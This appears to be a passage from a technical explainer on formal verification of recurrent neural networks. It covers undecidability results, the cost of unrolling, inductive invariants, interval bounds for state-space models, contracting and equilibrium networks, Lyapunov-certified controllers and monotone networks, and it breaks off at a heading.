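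A program may need unlimited memory, but the network has a fixed number of units, so the construction stores the memory in the digits of single numbers. It uses stacks, which are lists that a program reads and changes only at the top. Siegelmann and Sontag write a stack of zeros and ones as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 standing for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. Adding the symbol b to a stack q gives q/4 + b/2 + 1/4, and removing b from the top of a stack q gives 4q − 2b − 1. An empty stack is 0, adding a 1 makes it 0.75, and then adding a 0 makes it 0.4375. To read the top symbol, the network computes 4q − 2 and clips it. For 0.4375, this gives −0.25, which clips to 0, the symbol added last. The network can do all of these operations with weighted sums and clipping, and two stacks are enough to simulate a general-purpose computer.

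This matters for verification because no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops, which is known as the halting problem. One unit of the simulating network can signal that its program has stopped, so an algorithm that could always tell whether a unit ever reaches a given value would solve the halting problem. Siegelmann and Sontag conclude that it is undecidable whether a given unit ever outputs 0, and also whether a network ever settles into a fixed state.

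*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) considers ordinary recurrent networks with ReLUs that read a string of symbols and output a score, as a spam filter might. It is undecidable whether any string scores at least one half, so no verifier for such networks can be both sound and complete. Because this question is so basic, Bollig expects most non-trivial verification tasks for recurrent networks to be undecidable too. A sound verifier can still prove properties of many particular networks, because the theorem only excludes a method that succeeds on all of them.

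The result also assumes exact arithmetic and unlimited time, which real machines lack. Each symbol on a stack takes two binary digits, so a standard 64-bit floating-point number holds about 26 symbols. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that the question about a unit's output becomes decidable if every unit can only be 0 or 1, because the network then has finitely many states. Any network on fixed-precision hardware also has finitely many states.

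But a decidable question can still take far too long to answer. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, worked out the difficulty for state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks that includes Mamba. In these models, the new hidden state is a linear function of the old one. Alsmann and Lange ask whether any input sequence leads the model to accept, which is the question a verifier faces when it looks for a violation. Their main results are:

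- With exact arithmetic, the question is undecidable. It stays undecidable even if the number of digits is finite but grows with the logarithm of the input's length.
- With a cap on the input's length, it is NP-complete, like the feed-forward problem, provided that the cap itself counts towards the size of the problem.
- With a fixed number of digits and no cap, it is PSPACE-complete for models like Mamba, whose update depends on the current input. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and most computer scientists believe they are harder.

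Fixed precision limits how long a search must continue. A long enough run must repeat a complete internal state, and cutting out everything between the two occurrences leaves a shorter run with the same ending. If a model has L layers, each with d numbers of b bits, and accepts some sequence, then it accepts one of at most 2^(2Ldb) steps. For a single layer of 16 numbers with 16 bits each, that is 2^512, or about 10^154 steps. Violations will often show up much sooner, but finding none after a million steps does not rule them out.

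### What unrolling costs

The obvious way to verify a recurrent network over a fixed number of steps is to unroll it into one copy per step, with each copy passing its memory to the next, and then run an ordinary verifier on the resulting feed-forward network.

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) explain in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* that unrolling a network with n memory units over t steps adds (t − 1) × n nodes. With 300 memory units, as many as an ACAS Xu network has ReLUs, ten steps add 2,700 nodes. Speech recognition can involve hundreds of steps. Feed-forward verification is already exponentially hard in the worst case, so a problem ten times larger may take vastly more than ten times as long.

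Measurements in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) support this. The paper compared three methods on a network that lands a simulated spacecraft. The network had two recurrent layers of 32 units each, and each method checked whether the craft's tilt would be under 9 degrees after a given number of steps. The table shows how many seconds each method took, with a limit of 10,000.

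| Steps | Unrolling (RNSVerify, 2019) | Direct encoding (2023) | Direct encoding with quick bounds (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 7 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 437 | 27 | 14 |
| 5 | 7,972 | 80 | 50 |
| 6 | timed out | 100 | 72 |
| 10 | timed out | 2,241 | 553 |

The newer methods give the equations for each step directly to an optimisation solver, without building a large network first. The 2025 version also runs a fast bounding pass, which determines in advance whether many of the ReLUs are active or inactive. These are large improvements, but each step still adds more equations, and ten steps took more than nine minutes for a network with only 64 recurrent units.

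Cheaper methods that only compute bounds have a different problem, which is that the memory feeds their errors back in. Hosseini and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs between 0 and 1 and a single stored number z, which starts at 0. At each step,

z(t) = ReLU(ReLU(x2 − x1) − ReLU(x1 + x2) + z(t − 1)).

The subtracted term is always at least as large as the term before it, so z stays at 0. Interval analysis treats the two terms as unrelated, so its upper bound on z is 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. This error would occur once in a feed-forward network, but here it grows with every step.

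### A bound that holds at every step

An inductive invariant is a condition on the state that is true at the start and that every step preserves, so it always holds. For the network just described, "z is 0" is an inductive invariant, and checking it requires looking at only one step, however many steps the network runs. The safety certificates for controllers use the same idea.

Here is an example in which the state does change. A network stores one number s, which starts at 0, and updates it by

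s(t + 1) = ReLU(0.5·s(t) + x),

where each input x is between 0 and 1. Unrolling gives an upper bound for each step in turn:

- s(1) is at most 0.5 × 0 + 1 = 1.
- s(2) is at most 0.5 × 1 + 1 = 1.5.
- s(3) is at most 0.5 × 1.5 + 1 = 1.75.

These bounds are exact, but they cover only three steps, and a fourth step needs a new calculation. The condition "s is at most 2" holds at the start, since s is 0. If it holds before a step, then s is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 after the step. The condition is therefore an inductive invariant, and s never exceeds 2, however long the network runs.

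The check is a feed-forward problem. The analyst treats the old value of s as an input between 0 and 2, runs one step, and checks whether the output can exceed 2. This removes the loop because the check covers every old value in that range, no matter how or when the network could have reached it.

The same feature can make a true statement fail the check. In this network s never equals 2.5, since it never exceeds 2. But "s is not 2.5" is not an inductive invariant, because it allows s to be 3, and from there an input of 1 leads to 0.5 × 3 + 1 = 2.5. The network can never reach 3, but the check does not account for that. The remedy is to prove a stronger statement, such as "s is at most 2", which implies the original. The hard part of the method is finding a condition that is strong enough to be useful and still passes the check.

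Sometimes no such condition exists. If 0.5 is replaced with 1.1, "s is at most B" is sure to still hold after a step only if 1.1·B + 1 is at most B, which is impossible unless B is negative. As with the running total, no finite bound on s covers every step. If every input is 1, s reaches about 16 after ten steps, 1,164 after fifty and 138,000 after a hundred.

### Guessing an invariant and checking it

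Jacoby and colleagues automated this approach in a tool called RnnVerify. It first builds a "snapshot network", which represents the recurrent network at a single moment. Each memory unit becomes an ordinary input, and one extra input t represents the time. The snapshot network is one node larger than the original, no matter how many steps the property covers.

Without further constraints, the new inputs could take any value, including ones that the real memory never holds. RnnVerify restricts them with a guessed invariant, which says that each memory unit stays between two straight lines that start at 0 and rise or fall with time. The procedure is:

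1. Guess the slopes of the lines.
2. Ask the feed-forward verifier Marabou whether one step can take the memory outside them. If it can, the guess is too tight, so loosen it and try again.
3. If the guess passes, ask Marabou whether the property holds for every memory value between the lines.
4. If it does, the property is proved. If not, tighten the guess and return to step 2.

Jacoby and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network that adds each input, between −3 and 3, to its memory and applies a ReLU. They aim to show that the output stays below 16 for five steps. The guessed upper bound on the memory at the start of step t is 3(t − 1). This bound passes the check because it holds at step 1, when the memory is 0, and each step adds at most 3. At the start of step 5, the memory is therefore at most 12, so the output is at most 15, which proves the property.

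A wrong guess wastes time but can't produce a false proof, because Marabou checks every guess before RnnVerify relies on it. RnnVerify can therefore use any method of guessing. For a single memory unit, a binary search over the slopes is enough. When several units in a layer feed one another, loosening the bound on one can invalidate the bound on another, so RnnVerify uses an optimisation solver to find slopes that work for all the units together.

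The main benchmark used six speaker-recognition networks. Each had about 220 neurons, but only one or two layers had memory, with 2, 4 or 8 memory units per layer. Jacoby and colleagues tested each network on 25 inputs at every duration from 2 to 20 steps, which made 2,850 problems. In each, they checked whether changing every input number by up to 0.01 at each step could make the second most likely speaker score higher than the first.

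RnnVerify proved that this was impossible in 1,919 cases, or 67%. The median time per problem was about 5 seconds, although the slowest took over an hour and a half. The other 931 cases were inconclusive, so those networks might have been vulnerable, or they might have been robust but needed a better invariant to prove it. The proofs also don't establish full robustness, since they rule out only the runner-up among the 19 other speakers. The original inputs stayed constant over time, unlike real speech.

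The comparison with unrolling used a seventh, smaller network, because RNSVerify could not accept the others. Both tools proved every property in the main comparison, but RNSVerify's running time rose much faster with the number of steps. On a problem with 180 steps, RnnVerify finished in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours. A test on one small network is weak evidence about absolute speed, but the two methods scale differently as a direct result of their design.

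RnnVerify tended to prove fewer properties as the number of steps grew, and the worked example shows why. For the network with the coefficient 0.5, the tightest linear bound that passes the check is that s is at most t after t steps. This bound keeps rising after the state has levelled off, so after 100 steps it allows s to be 100, when s is really below 2. For the same reason, RnnVerify's proofs only hold up to a number of steps that the user sets in advance. A constant bound would hold for any number of steps, but RnnVerify doesn't search for one.

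### Invariants for a controller and its surroundings

Hosseini and colleagues look for invariants that hold for any number of steps in closed-loop systems with recurrent controllers, where the state includes both the network's memory and the physical system. They prove that properties over a fixed number of steps are decidable in this setting but properties over an unbounded number of steps are not, so their search for an invariant can end without an answer.

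They search in two ways. The first starts from the possible initial states and adds the states that can follow until a step adds nothing new. The second starts from all conceivable states and repeatedly applies the system's step to the whole set until every remaining state satisfies the property.

The test case was a cart that moves left and right to balance a pole. The property to verify was that the pole always stays within a given angle of vertical and the cart always stays within a given distance of the centre. For a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units, the tool proved this at all four angle limits, from 4.5 to 18 degrees, in 5 to 12 seconds each. For a network with a single layer of 16 units, it refuted the property in under 3 seconds.

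A single layer of 32 units was much harder to verify. The tool proved the property at 4.5 degrees in 41 seconds but timed out at 6 and 18 degrees, even though the proof at 4.5 degrees implies both. Success therefore depends on the search as well as the controller. As with the simulated drone, the proofs cover only an approximation of the physics, in this case a piecewise-linear one.

### Gated networks and state-space models

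Most recurrent networks in practical use have been more complicated than these. The LSTM (long short-term memory) and the similar but simpler GRU contain gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new input to let in. The network computes the gates from its input and its previous state, then multiplies them by other changing quantities. The product of two changing quantities is a curved surface, so it can't be split exactly into straight pieces as a ReLU can.

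POPQORN (2019) and PROVER (2021) enclosed each of these surfaces between two planes, one above and one below. PROVER could also adjust its planes to suit the property being verified. Both unroll the network, and *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) notes that such verifiers need more computation as the input gets longer.

Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, start from POPQORN's bounds and add case splits. For simple recurrent networks without gates, they split a neuron's range at zero, as feed-forward verifiers do. The timing of a split matters because an error at an early step passes through all the later ones. They therefore estimate how much each neuron contributes to the answer, select the most influential and split the earliest of those first. To limit computation, they stop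 splitting at a fixed depth. In their illustration, the correct label's score is at least 0.18 but a rival's could be as high as 0.21, so the bounds cannot show that the correct label wins. After one split at the first step, the correct label's lower bound exceeds the rival's upper bound in both cases (0.23 against 0.19, and 0.27 against 0.17). On two image benchmarks presented as sequences, the method verified more inputs than POPQORN-style bounds alone.

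Xie and Alanwar set out to avoid unrolling. They study when plain intervals remain useful for inputs of any length, and find that the answer depends on how the network updates its state. In Mamba, each number h in the hidden state follows

h(t) = a·h(t − 1) + u,

where a is between 0 and 1, and both a and u depend on recent inputs but not on h. Once the analyst has ranges for a and u, intervals lose nothing further from one step to the next, and they settle at a finite size that a short formula gives directly. If a is 0.5 and u is between 0 and 1, the formula gives the range from 0 to 2, which is the invariant from the worked example.

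Some other state-space models rotate their state as they update it. Interval analysis gives loose bounds for these models because it must enclose each rotated box in a larger upright one. Xie and Alanwar give an example with two stored numbers, in which each step rotates the state and shrinks it by about 15%. If each input can vary by up to ε, the state never moves more than 5ε from zero, but after 50 steps interval analysis allows each number to be as large as 23,000ε. Discs avoid this problem because a rotated disc is still a disc. In two trained models of this kind, discs certified 89% and 93.5% of the test documents against tiny changes to the input, in the limit of an infinitely long preceding text, while boxes certified none.

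LSTMs and GRUs are harder to verify because their gates depend on the state. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM whose actual states converge over time while its interval bounds widen. They saw the same effect in trained networks. They measured how far the numbers representing a single word could vary before intervals failed to guarantee the network's answer. When the word was 16 steps from the end, this margin was about one ten-thousandth of its value for the last word, and from 128 steps back, intervals guaranteed nothing. Methods that track relations between quantities worked over more steps but took longer. CROWN, which uses linear bounds, still gave useful results at 64 steps, with each bound taking nearly three minutes. It is an open question whether any fixed-size description can bound gated networks equally well at every length.

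Even where intervals work, a guarantee for every length is hard to obtain. Xie and Alanwar tested networks that classify film reviews, with any number of copies of a passage placed before the review. For models with ordinary training, certificates covering every number of copies succeeded on at most 0.5% of reviews, even for tiny changes to the input. Training designed for certification helped considerably. A simplified GRU whose gates depend only on the input reached 84% accuracy and was certified on 72% of reviews, even when words could also be replaced by synonyms.

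However, these models could retain information only for a limited time, and after 4,096 words of neutral text they held no detectable trace of the review. This forgetting is partly why such models are easier to certify. The networks were also tiny, with two layers of width 64, so the results don't show that the method would work for a large language model.

### Whether a finite run is enough

Every real deployment ends at some point, so the longest possible run is finite. When inputs are short, unrolling the network to that length is sufficient and undecidability is irrelevant. If a classifier only ever receives 20 steps of sound and resets before each input, a proof for 20 steps covers everything it will do. With a cap on length, the problem is in the same complexity class as feed-forward verification.

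A controller that makes ten decisions per second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, whereas the best method in the spacecraft comparison took nine minutes to analyze ten steps. Unrolling would have to improve enormously to cover an hour of operation.

Engineers also cannot safely verify a short run and assume that the rest will be similar. Suppose a stored number starts at 0 and follows h(t) = 0.999·h(t − 1) + 0.001·x, with x between 0 and 1, and the output becomes unsafe once h passes 0.5. After 500 steps h is still below 0.4. It can first pass 0.5 at step 693, so a correct analysis of the first 500 steps would miss the failure.

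Xie and Alanwar show that a model trained to have tight bounds on short inputs can achieve them by making parts of its state change more slowly, which hides the variation without removing it. In their first round of training, Mamba and the simplified GRU lost their certificates for unlimited text, mostly because parts of the state changed too slowly for the changes to show up within the 512-word training documents.

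Engineers can make a ten-step proof hold for as long as the system runs by having software reset the hidden state to its starting value every ten steps. The proof then covers every period between resets. With these resets, even the network with the coefficient 1.1 never exceeds 16, but the network can't use any information from before the last reset. In a closed loop, resetting the network doesn't reset the vehicle, so the proof would have to allow for every position and speed the vehicle might have at that moment.

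## Recurrent networks built to be stable

Unrolling and invariants are methods for proving properties of a finished recurrent network. Engineers can instead design the network so that its loops provably settle, whatever weights training produces. This is less strict than banning loops, because the network can still have memory as long as the memory fades.

### Contraction

A network is contracting if two runs with the same inputs but different starting states draw together at a guaranteed rate. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, define this by the inequality

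|x(t) − x′(t)| ≤ K·α^t·|x(0) − x′(0)|,

where x(t) and x′(t) are the states of the two runs after t steps. K and α are fixed numbers, with K positive and α at least 0 but below 1. If K is 1 and α is 0.9, the gap shrinks by at least a tenth at every step. A larger K lets the gap grow for a while first. The one-state network with the coefficient 0.5 is contracting, because each step at least halves the gap. The version with 1.1 is not.

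Contraction limits how much error can accumulate. Suppose rounding or a loose bound adds an error of at most 0.01 to the state at every step. If K is 1 and α is 0.9, the latest error counts in full, the one before it counts for at most 0.9 of its size, and so on. The total is at most 0.01 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, however long the network runs. In the running-total network, the same errors could add up to 100,000 after ten million steps.

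Contraction also lets a verifier cover an endless run by unrolling a finite number of steps. If two states can never be more than 10 apart, anything that happened more than 100 steps ago changes the present state by less than 0.0003. The verifier can therefore unroll the last 100 steps from any allowed state and add that margin. It has to use the contraction bound itself, because plain intervals can keep widening even when the true states converge, as they did for Xie and Alanwar's LSTM.

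Contraction is not the same as correctness. A collision-avoidance network that always outputs "clear of conflict" is perfectly contracting.

Common recurrent designs don't guarantee contraction, the property that nearby runs converge. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) notes this about the standard GRU and proposes a "Contracting GRU", whose update includes a term that constantly pulls the state towards zero. Nearby runs converge only if the rate at which they separate is negative. In the first layer, this rate never exceeded −2.16 over 26,888 time steps of validation data.

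### Loops that settle within a single input

An equilibrium network has a loop but no memory. Its output z is the solution of

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b),

where x is the input, σ is an activation function such as the ReLU, and W, U and b are weights. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, describe this as an infinitely deep network in which every layer has the same weights and receives the same input. The output depends on x alone, but only if the equation has exactly one solution.

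Often it doesn't. Take a network with a single number z, so that the equation is z = ReLU(wz + c), with c standing for the input and the constant:

- If w = 0.5 and c = 1, the only solution is z = 2.
- If w = 2 and c = 1, there is no solution. z would have to equal 2z + 1, which makes it −1, and a ReLU never outputs a negative number.
- If w = 2 and c = −1, both z = 0 and z = 1 are solutions. The answer then depends on where the solver starts, so a property could hold for one answer and fail for the other.

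Keeping w below 1 prevents both failures. When z rises by 1, the right-hand side rises by less than 1, so the right-hand side minus z falls steadily and crosses zero exactly once. The corresponding condition for a full network, called strong monotonicity, is that z·(z − Wz) is at least m|z|² for every z, where m is a fixed positive number.

Weights that satisfy the condition at the start of training often violate it later. Winston and Kolter avoid this by never training W directly. They train two unrestricted matrices A and B and compute

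W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. In the one-number case the B terms cancel, which leaves w = 1 − m − a². Since a² is never negative, w cannot exceed 1 − m, whatever value training gives to a. Winston and Kolter also prove the converse, that every W satisfying the condition can be written this way, so the formula excludes nothing that the condition allows.

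Repeatedly applying the equation can fail to find the solution even when it is unique. With w = −3 and c = 4, the solution is 1, but starting from z = 0 gives 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on. Taking only a fifth of each step gives 0.8, 0.96, 0.992 and so on, which converges to 1. Winston and Kolter use solvers that are guaranteed to converge. When they trained networks of the same structure with a standard solver, all of them diverged within a few epochs, even those with the monotone weights.

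They tested their networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A version with 172,000 weights reached 74% accuracy, compared with 59% for the best earlier design of that size that also guaranteed a unique solution. A version with about a million weights reached 89% when altered copies of the training images were added to the training set. The solver needed about 20 evaluations per batch for the smaller models, and more as training went on.

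### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Revay and colleagues combined an equilibrium layer with memory. At each step, their recurrent equilibrium network (REN) takes the memory x and the input u and computes:

1. the neuron outputs w, by solving w = σ(D11·w + C1·x + D12·u + b1);
2. the next memory, A·x + B1·w + B2·u + b2;
3. the output y = C2·x + D21·w + D22·u + b3.

All the other letters are weights. If D11 has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, each neuron depends only on earlier ones, so the graph within a step is acyclic and the only loop runs through the memory.

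To show that a REN is contracting, take two runs with the same inputs and let Δx be the difference between their memories. Measure the gap by V = Δxᵀ·P·Δx, where P is positive definite, meaning that V is positive unless Δx is zero. The activation function must have a slope between 0 and 1, as the ReLU does, which limits how far the neurons can drive the runs apart. Revay and colleagues prove that V shrinks by a fixed factor at every step if the following matrix is positive definite for some P and some diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries:

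[P, −C1ᵀΛ; −ΛC1, 2Λ − ΛD11 − D11ᵀΛ] − [A, B1]ᵀ·P·[A, B1].

The semicolon separates the two rows of blocks. For the one-state network with coefficient c, choosing P = Λ = 1 gives the matrix with rows (1, −c) and (−c, 1), which is positive definite exactly when c² is below 1. This choice therefore satisfies the condition for c = 0.5, but no choice of P and Λ satisfies it for c = 1.1. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) notes that the condition also guarantees a unique solution for w.

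A larger matrix condition adds a gain limit γ, which the designer chooses. For two runs from the same starting state, the total difference between their outputs is at most γ times the total difference between their inputs, over any number of steps, so γ is a Lipschitz constant for whole sequences.

Ordinary training could easily break these conditions, because each update moves the weights without regard to them. Solving the matrix inequalities during training is often intractable for large networks, according to *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025). Revay and colleagues use the same kind of trick as Winston and Kolter. They rewrite the contraction condition so that it says only that a certain matrix H is positive definite, and then work backwards:

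1. Take a matrix X of unrestricted numbers.
2. Compute H = XᵀX + εI, with ε a small positive number. This is positive definite for every X.
3. Read the weights A, B1, C1 and D11 off the blocks of H, with the help of a few more unrestricted numbers.
4. Run the network on the training data and adjust X to reduce the error.

Every choice of X gives a contracting network, so training cannot leave the safe set. The construction also supplies P and Λ, so a reviewer who doesn't trust the training code can use them and the finished weights to check the matrix condition directly. This is much easier than verifying a ReLU network.

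### What the guarantee cost in experiments

One of the tests used vibration data from an F-16 fighter, recorded by three accelerometers while a shaker on the wing vibrated the aircraft. Each network had about 118,000 weights and predicted the accelerometer measurements. The table shows results for acyclic RENs with different gain limits. A gradient search found the gains in the middle column, so each network's true maximum gain lies between that figure and its limit.

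| Gain limit | Largest gain found | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| none | 91.0 | 16.2% |

Contraction alone did not reduce accuracy here, since the RENs with loose limits slightly outperformed an LSTM. A tight gain limit nearly doubled the error but made the network more robust. A small, deliberately chosen disturbance to the input changed the LSTM's output by 290 times the disturbance's size and an ordinary recurrent network's by 980 times, compared with 8.6 and 37 times for two RENs.

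Contraction is especially useful for estimating a state that sensors can't measure directly. If the true state is one possible run of the estimator, and all runs converge to each other, the estimate converges to the truth from any starting guess. Revay and colleagues trained a REN to estimate the state of a simulated chemical reaction, described by 51 numbers, from one sensor in the middle. From a wrong initial guess, it soon matched the true state, whereas a plain simulation from the same guess never did. A learned estimator usually makes a small error at each step, which leaves a lasting error at most proportional to the one-step error divided by 1 − α.

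The equilibrium layer is slow on graphics processors, because they work best when doing many calculations at once. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) replaces it with an ordinary feed-forward network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The linear part around this network has a gain below 1, so a difference shrinks on each pass around the loop. Over five tasks, the new design ran 14.5 to 45.7 times faster than acyclic RENs with a similar number of weights. It was slightly less accurate at predicting the F-16 vibrations and classifying CIFAR-10 images one pixel at a time, but better at state estimation.

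### Forgetting, and networks wrongly excluded

Some tasks are impossible for a contracting network. One is storing a 0 or a 1 until a reset signal arrives. Two runs that start with different values stay 1 apart until the reset, so a network that does this isn't contracting. For the same reason, a contracting network can't keep a running total.

Bringing α closer to 1 lengthens the memory but weakens the guarantee. With K = 1 and α = 0.9, a difference of 1 in the state is certain to fall below 0.001 within 66 steps, and errors accumulate to at most 10 times the error per step. With α = 0.999, the difference can take up to 6,905 steps to fall that far, and errors can accumulate to 1,000 times the error per step. No choice of weights avoids this trade-off, because both figures depend on the same α. If only a few values need to last, ordinary software can store them outside the network, as ACAS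 Xu does with its previous advisory.

Another drawback is that tests for contraction can reject networks that do settle. According to *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026), conditions can be overly conservative if they ignore some of the structure of common activation functions, such as the fact that most never decrease. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, derive sharper conditions for two standard families of recurrent network, and find that continuous-time models with never-decreasing activations allow the widest choice of weights. RENs already include all the sets of contracting recurrent networks known when Revay and colleagues published, so they are probably limited mainly by what contraction itself rules out.

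Engineers who prefer a conventional gated network can also test it for stability after training. In *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit neural networks*, De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026) give conditions on the weights that guarantee that a simplified gated network is stable. They also give a training method that moves the weights back whenever they violate the conditions, and they report accuracy comparable to that of other recurrent networks.

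### Controllers with a Lyapunov proof

A contracting controller can still make a vehicle unstable. Contraction is defined for runs with the same inputs, but in a closed loop the inputs depend on the earlier outputs. The controller that outputs −2.5e is trivially contracting because it has no memory, but the vehicle overshoots by more each time.

Revay and colleagues consider a vehicle or machine (the "plant") with linear dynamics and start from a standard controller that stabilises it and predicts each measurement. A REN receives only the prediction error and adds a correction to the controller's command. If the model of the plant is exact, the prediction accounts for the correction, so the correction never affects the prediction error. The REN therefore adds no new feedback loop, and any contracting REN leaves the system stable.

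Nonlinear plants usually need a different kind of proof, based on a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step, as the energy of a pendulum falls with friction. For the controller that outputs −0.5e, V = e² works because each step halves the error and so cuts V to a quarter. The same V fails for the controller that overshoots, because e² more than doubles at each step.

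Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train a neural controller and V together. They write V in a form that is always zero at the target and positive elsewhere, which leaves one condition to verify. For every state in a chosen box, at least one of the following must hold:

- V is at least ρ, so the state is outside the region the proof covers.
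- The next state is inside the box, and V has fallen by at least a fixed fraction.

The certified region contains every state in the box where V is below ρ. A run that starts there never leaves, and it approaches the target because V keeps falling. Like an inductive invariant, the condition concerns only one step.

As with the safety certificates for controllers, the check can be written as one acyclic graph. Yang and colleagues verify this graph with α,β-CROWN, which splits the box wherever its bounds are too loose, and repeat the check with different values of ρ to find the largest that passes.

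Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in the box, but certified only the largest region of the form "V is below some level" that fitted inside it. Yang and colleagues give an example in which two numbers, each between −1 and 1, shrink by a tenth at every step. With V as the sum of their squares, the older approach certifies a circle of area 3.14, while the new one certifies the whole box, a square of area 4.

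Yang and colleagues' method also covers controllers that cannot measure the full state. A second network keeps a running estimate of the state from sensor readings, which is a form of memory, and they treat the estimation error as part of the state in the proof. They certified such a controller for a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane and senses its surroundings with six laser beams.

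### How large the certified regions are

Yang and colleagues look for violations with a fast gradient search, retrain on them, and run the verifier only at the end. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, instead train the networks to tighten the verifier's bounds, and split difficult parts of the box during training. For the drone with full information, this cut the verification time from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds and made the certified region 16 times larger. The table shows the certified region's share of the box for four of their systems, calculated from their estimated volumes.

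| System | State variables | Share of box certified | Pieces the verifier examined | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 88% | 12 | 1.8 seconds |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 8% | 18 thousand | 2.7 seconds |
| Drone, full information | 6 | 1% | 154 million | 49 seconds |
| Drone, laser sensor | 8 | 0.1% | 2.7 billion | 0.8 hours |

The shares are small partly because of the number of dimensions. A six-dimensional box with sides 46% as long as the original's has only 1% of its volume. But the number of pieces shows why the method struggles as dimensions are added, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested only low-dimensional systems.

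Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, report regions up to 150,000 times larger than earlier ones. The 150,000-fold increase is for the six-variable drone, where they searched for violations and found none but did not prove convergence across the region. They proved only that runs starting in a smaller region never leave it, which took 58 hours. The largest improvement with a full proof was about 330-fold, for the pole on a cart, and took 21 hours to prove. For a drone with twelve state variables, more than a million simulated flights all converged, but longer searches often still found states that violated the Lyapunov condition.

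These proofs often leave out a small area around the target, where V changes too little for the bounds to confirm that it falls. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for engineers, the verifier checks only the states where V lies between two chosen levels. Li and colleagues prove that if V falls throughout such a range, and a further check at the edge of the box succeeds, every run from the larger region enters the small one and stays there. Each drone problem in the 2026 verification competition covers an even narrower set of states, a randomly chosen ring between two levels of V, as Ladner and colleagues explain, so solving one doesn't certify a whole region.

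Some published guarantees have also been wrong. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier study's verification of an aircraft model had skipped parts of the box, and that the study's training no longer worked once they fixed this. Li and colleagues found that two earlier methods did not ensure that the system would stay at its target after reaching it, which invalidated the methods' convergence guarantees.

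### When the model of the plant is wrong

A Lyapunov proof applies only to the equations the engineers wrote down, so a correct proof does not guarantee that the real vehicle is stable. Suppose they prove that the gentle controller is stable, but the real vehicle responds to each command five times as strongly as the model predicts. A command of −0.5e then moves the vehicle by −2.5e, which is the unstable case.

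The REN controller for linear plants has the same weakness. If the model is inexact, the correction affects the prediction error, which creates the loop the design was meant to avoid. A gain limit can help, because a loop is stable if its parts are stable and the product of their gains is below 1. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025), which uses RENs to fly drones, calls such limits essential for stability when the model and the real system differ. Engineers still need a trustworthy bound on how wrong the model could be, and a tighter gain limit leaves the network less freedom to improve control.

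Engineers can also work from recorded data instead of a model derived by hand. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does this for a magnet that holds an iron ball in the air. The solver dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions throughout a chosen region. Using data avoids errors in a hand-derived model, but the guarantee then depends on how well the data represent the machine.

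## Networks built to be monotone or to have bounded sensitivity

The formula for a REN's weights makes the network contracting over time, whatever parameter values training produces. Engineers can apply the same strategy to feed-forward networks by choosing an architecture in which a property of a single forward pass holds for every possible set of weights. One short proof then replaces the searches that Reluplex ran on each trained ACAS Xu network, and the proof remains valid after retraining.

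Monotonicity and bounded sensitivity both suit this approach. A network is monotone in an input if raising that input while holding the others fixed never lowers the output. It has bounded sensitivity if its Lipschitz constant has a known upper limit, which means that the output changes by at most that limit times the size of the change in the input.

### Requirements about direction

A system that warns pilots of a runway overrun has to estimate the aircraft's stopping distance. The reference models that engineers use for such estimates usually need too much memory and computing power to run on board, according to Airbus' 2022 slides *High probabilistic guarantees and formal verification*. A surrogate, which is a small network trained to imitate the reference model, could run on board instead.

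Nobody can list the exact braking distance for every possible landing, but engineers can easily specify the direction of some effects. At the same speed and weight, a wet runway should never give a shorter estimated braking distance than a dry one, and a longer runway should never make a landing look less safe. These requirements only compare the outputs for two inputs, so engineers can impose them over the whole operating range without knowing the right answer for either input.

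That range also makes the requirement hard to check after training. In *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, a thesis prepared with Airbus, Vidot (2022) explains that monotonicity is harder to verify than robustness because it concerns all inputs, not just those near a given input.

The simplest monotone network has no negative weights and uses activation functions that never decrease, such as the ReLU. Raising an input therefore can't lower any later activation or the output. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that these networks can have limited expressive power. With ReLUs, for instance, the graph of the output can bend upwards but never downwards, so no such network can compute the smaller of x and 1, which rises and then levels off. For the safety certificates of control systems, the paper proposes a design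 that takes the minimum of several monotone networks, and proves that this design can approximate monotone functions in general.

### Adding a slope

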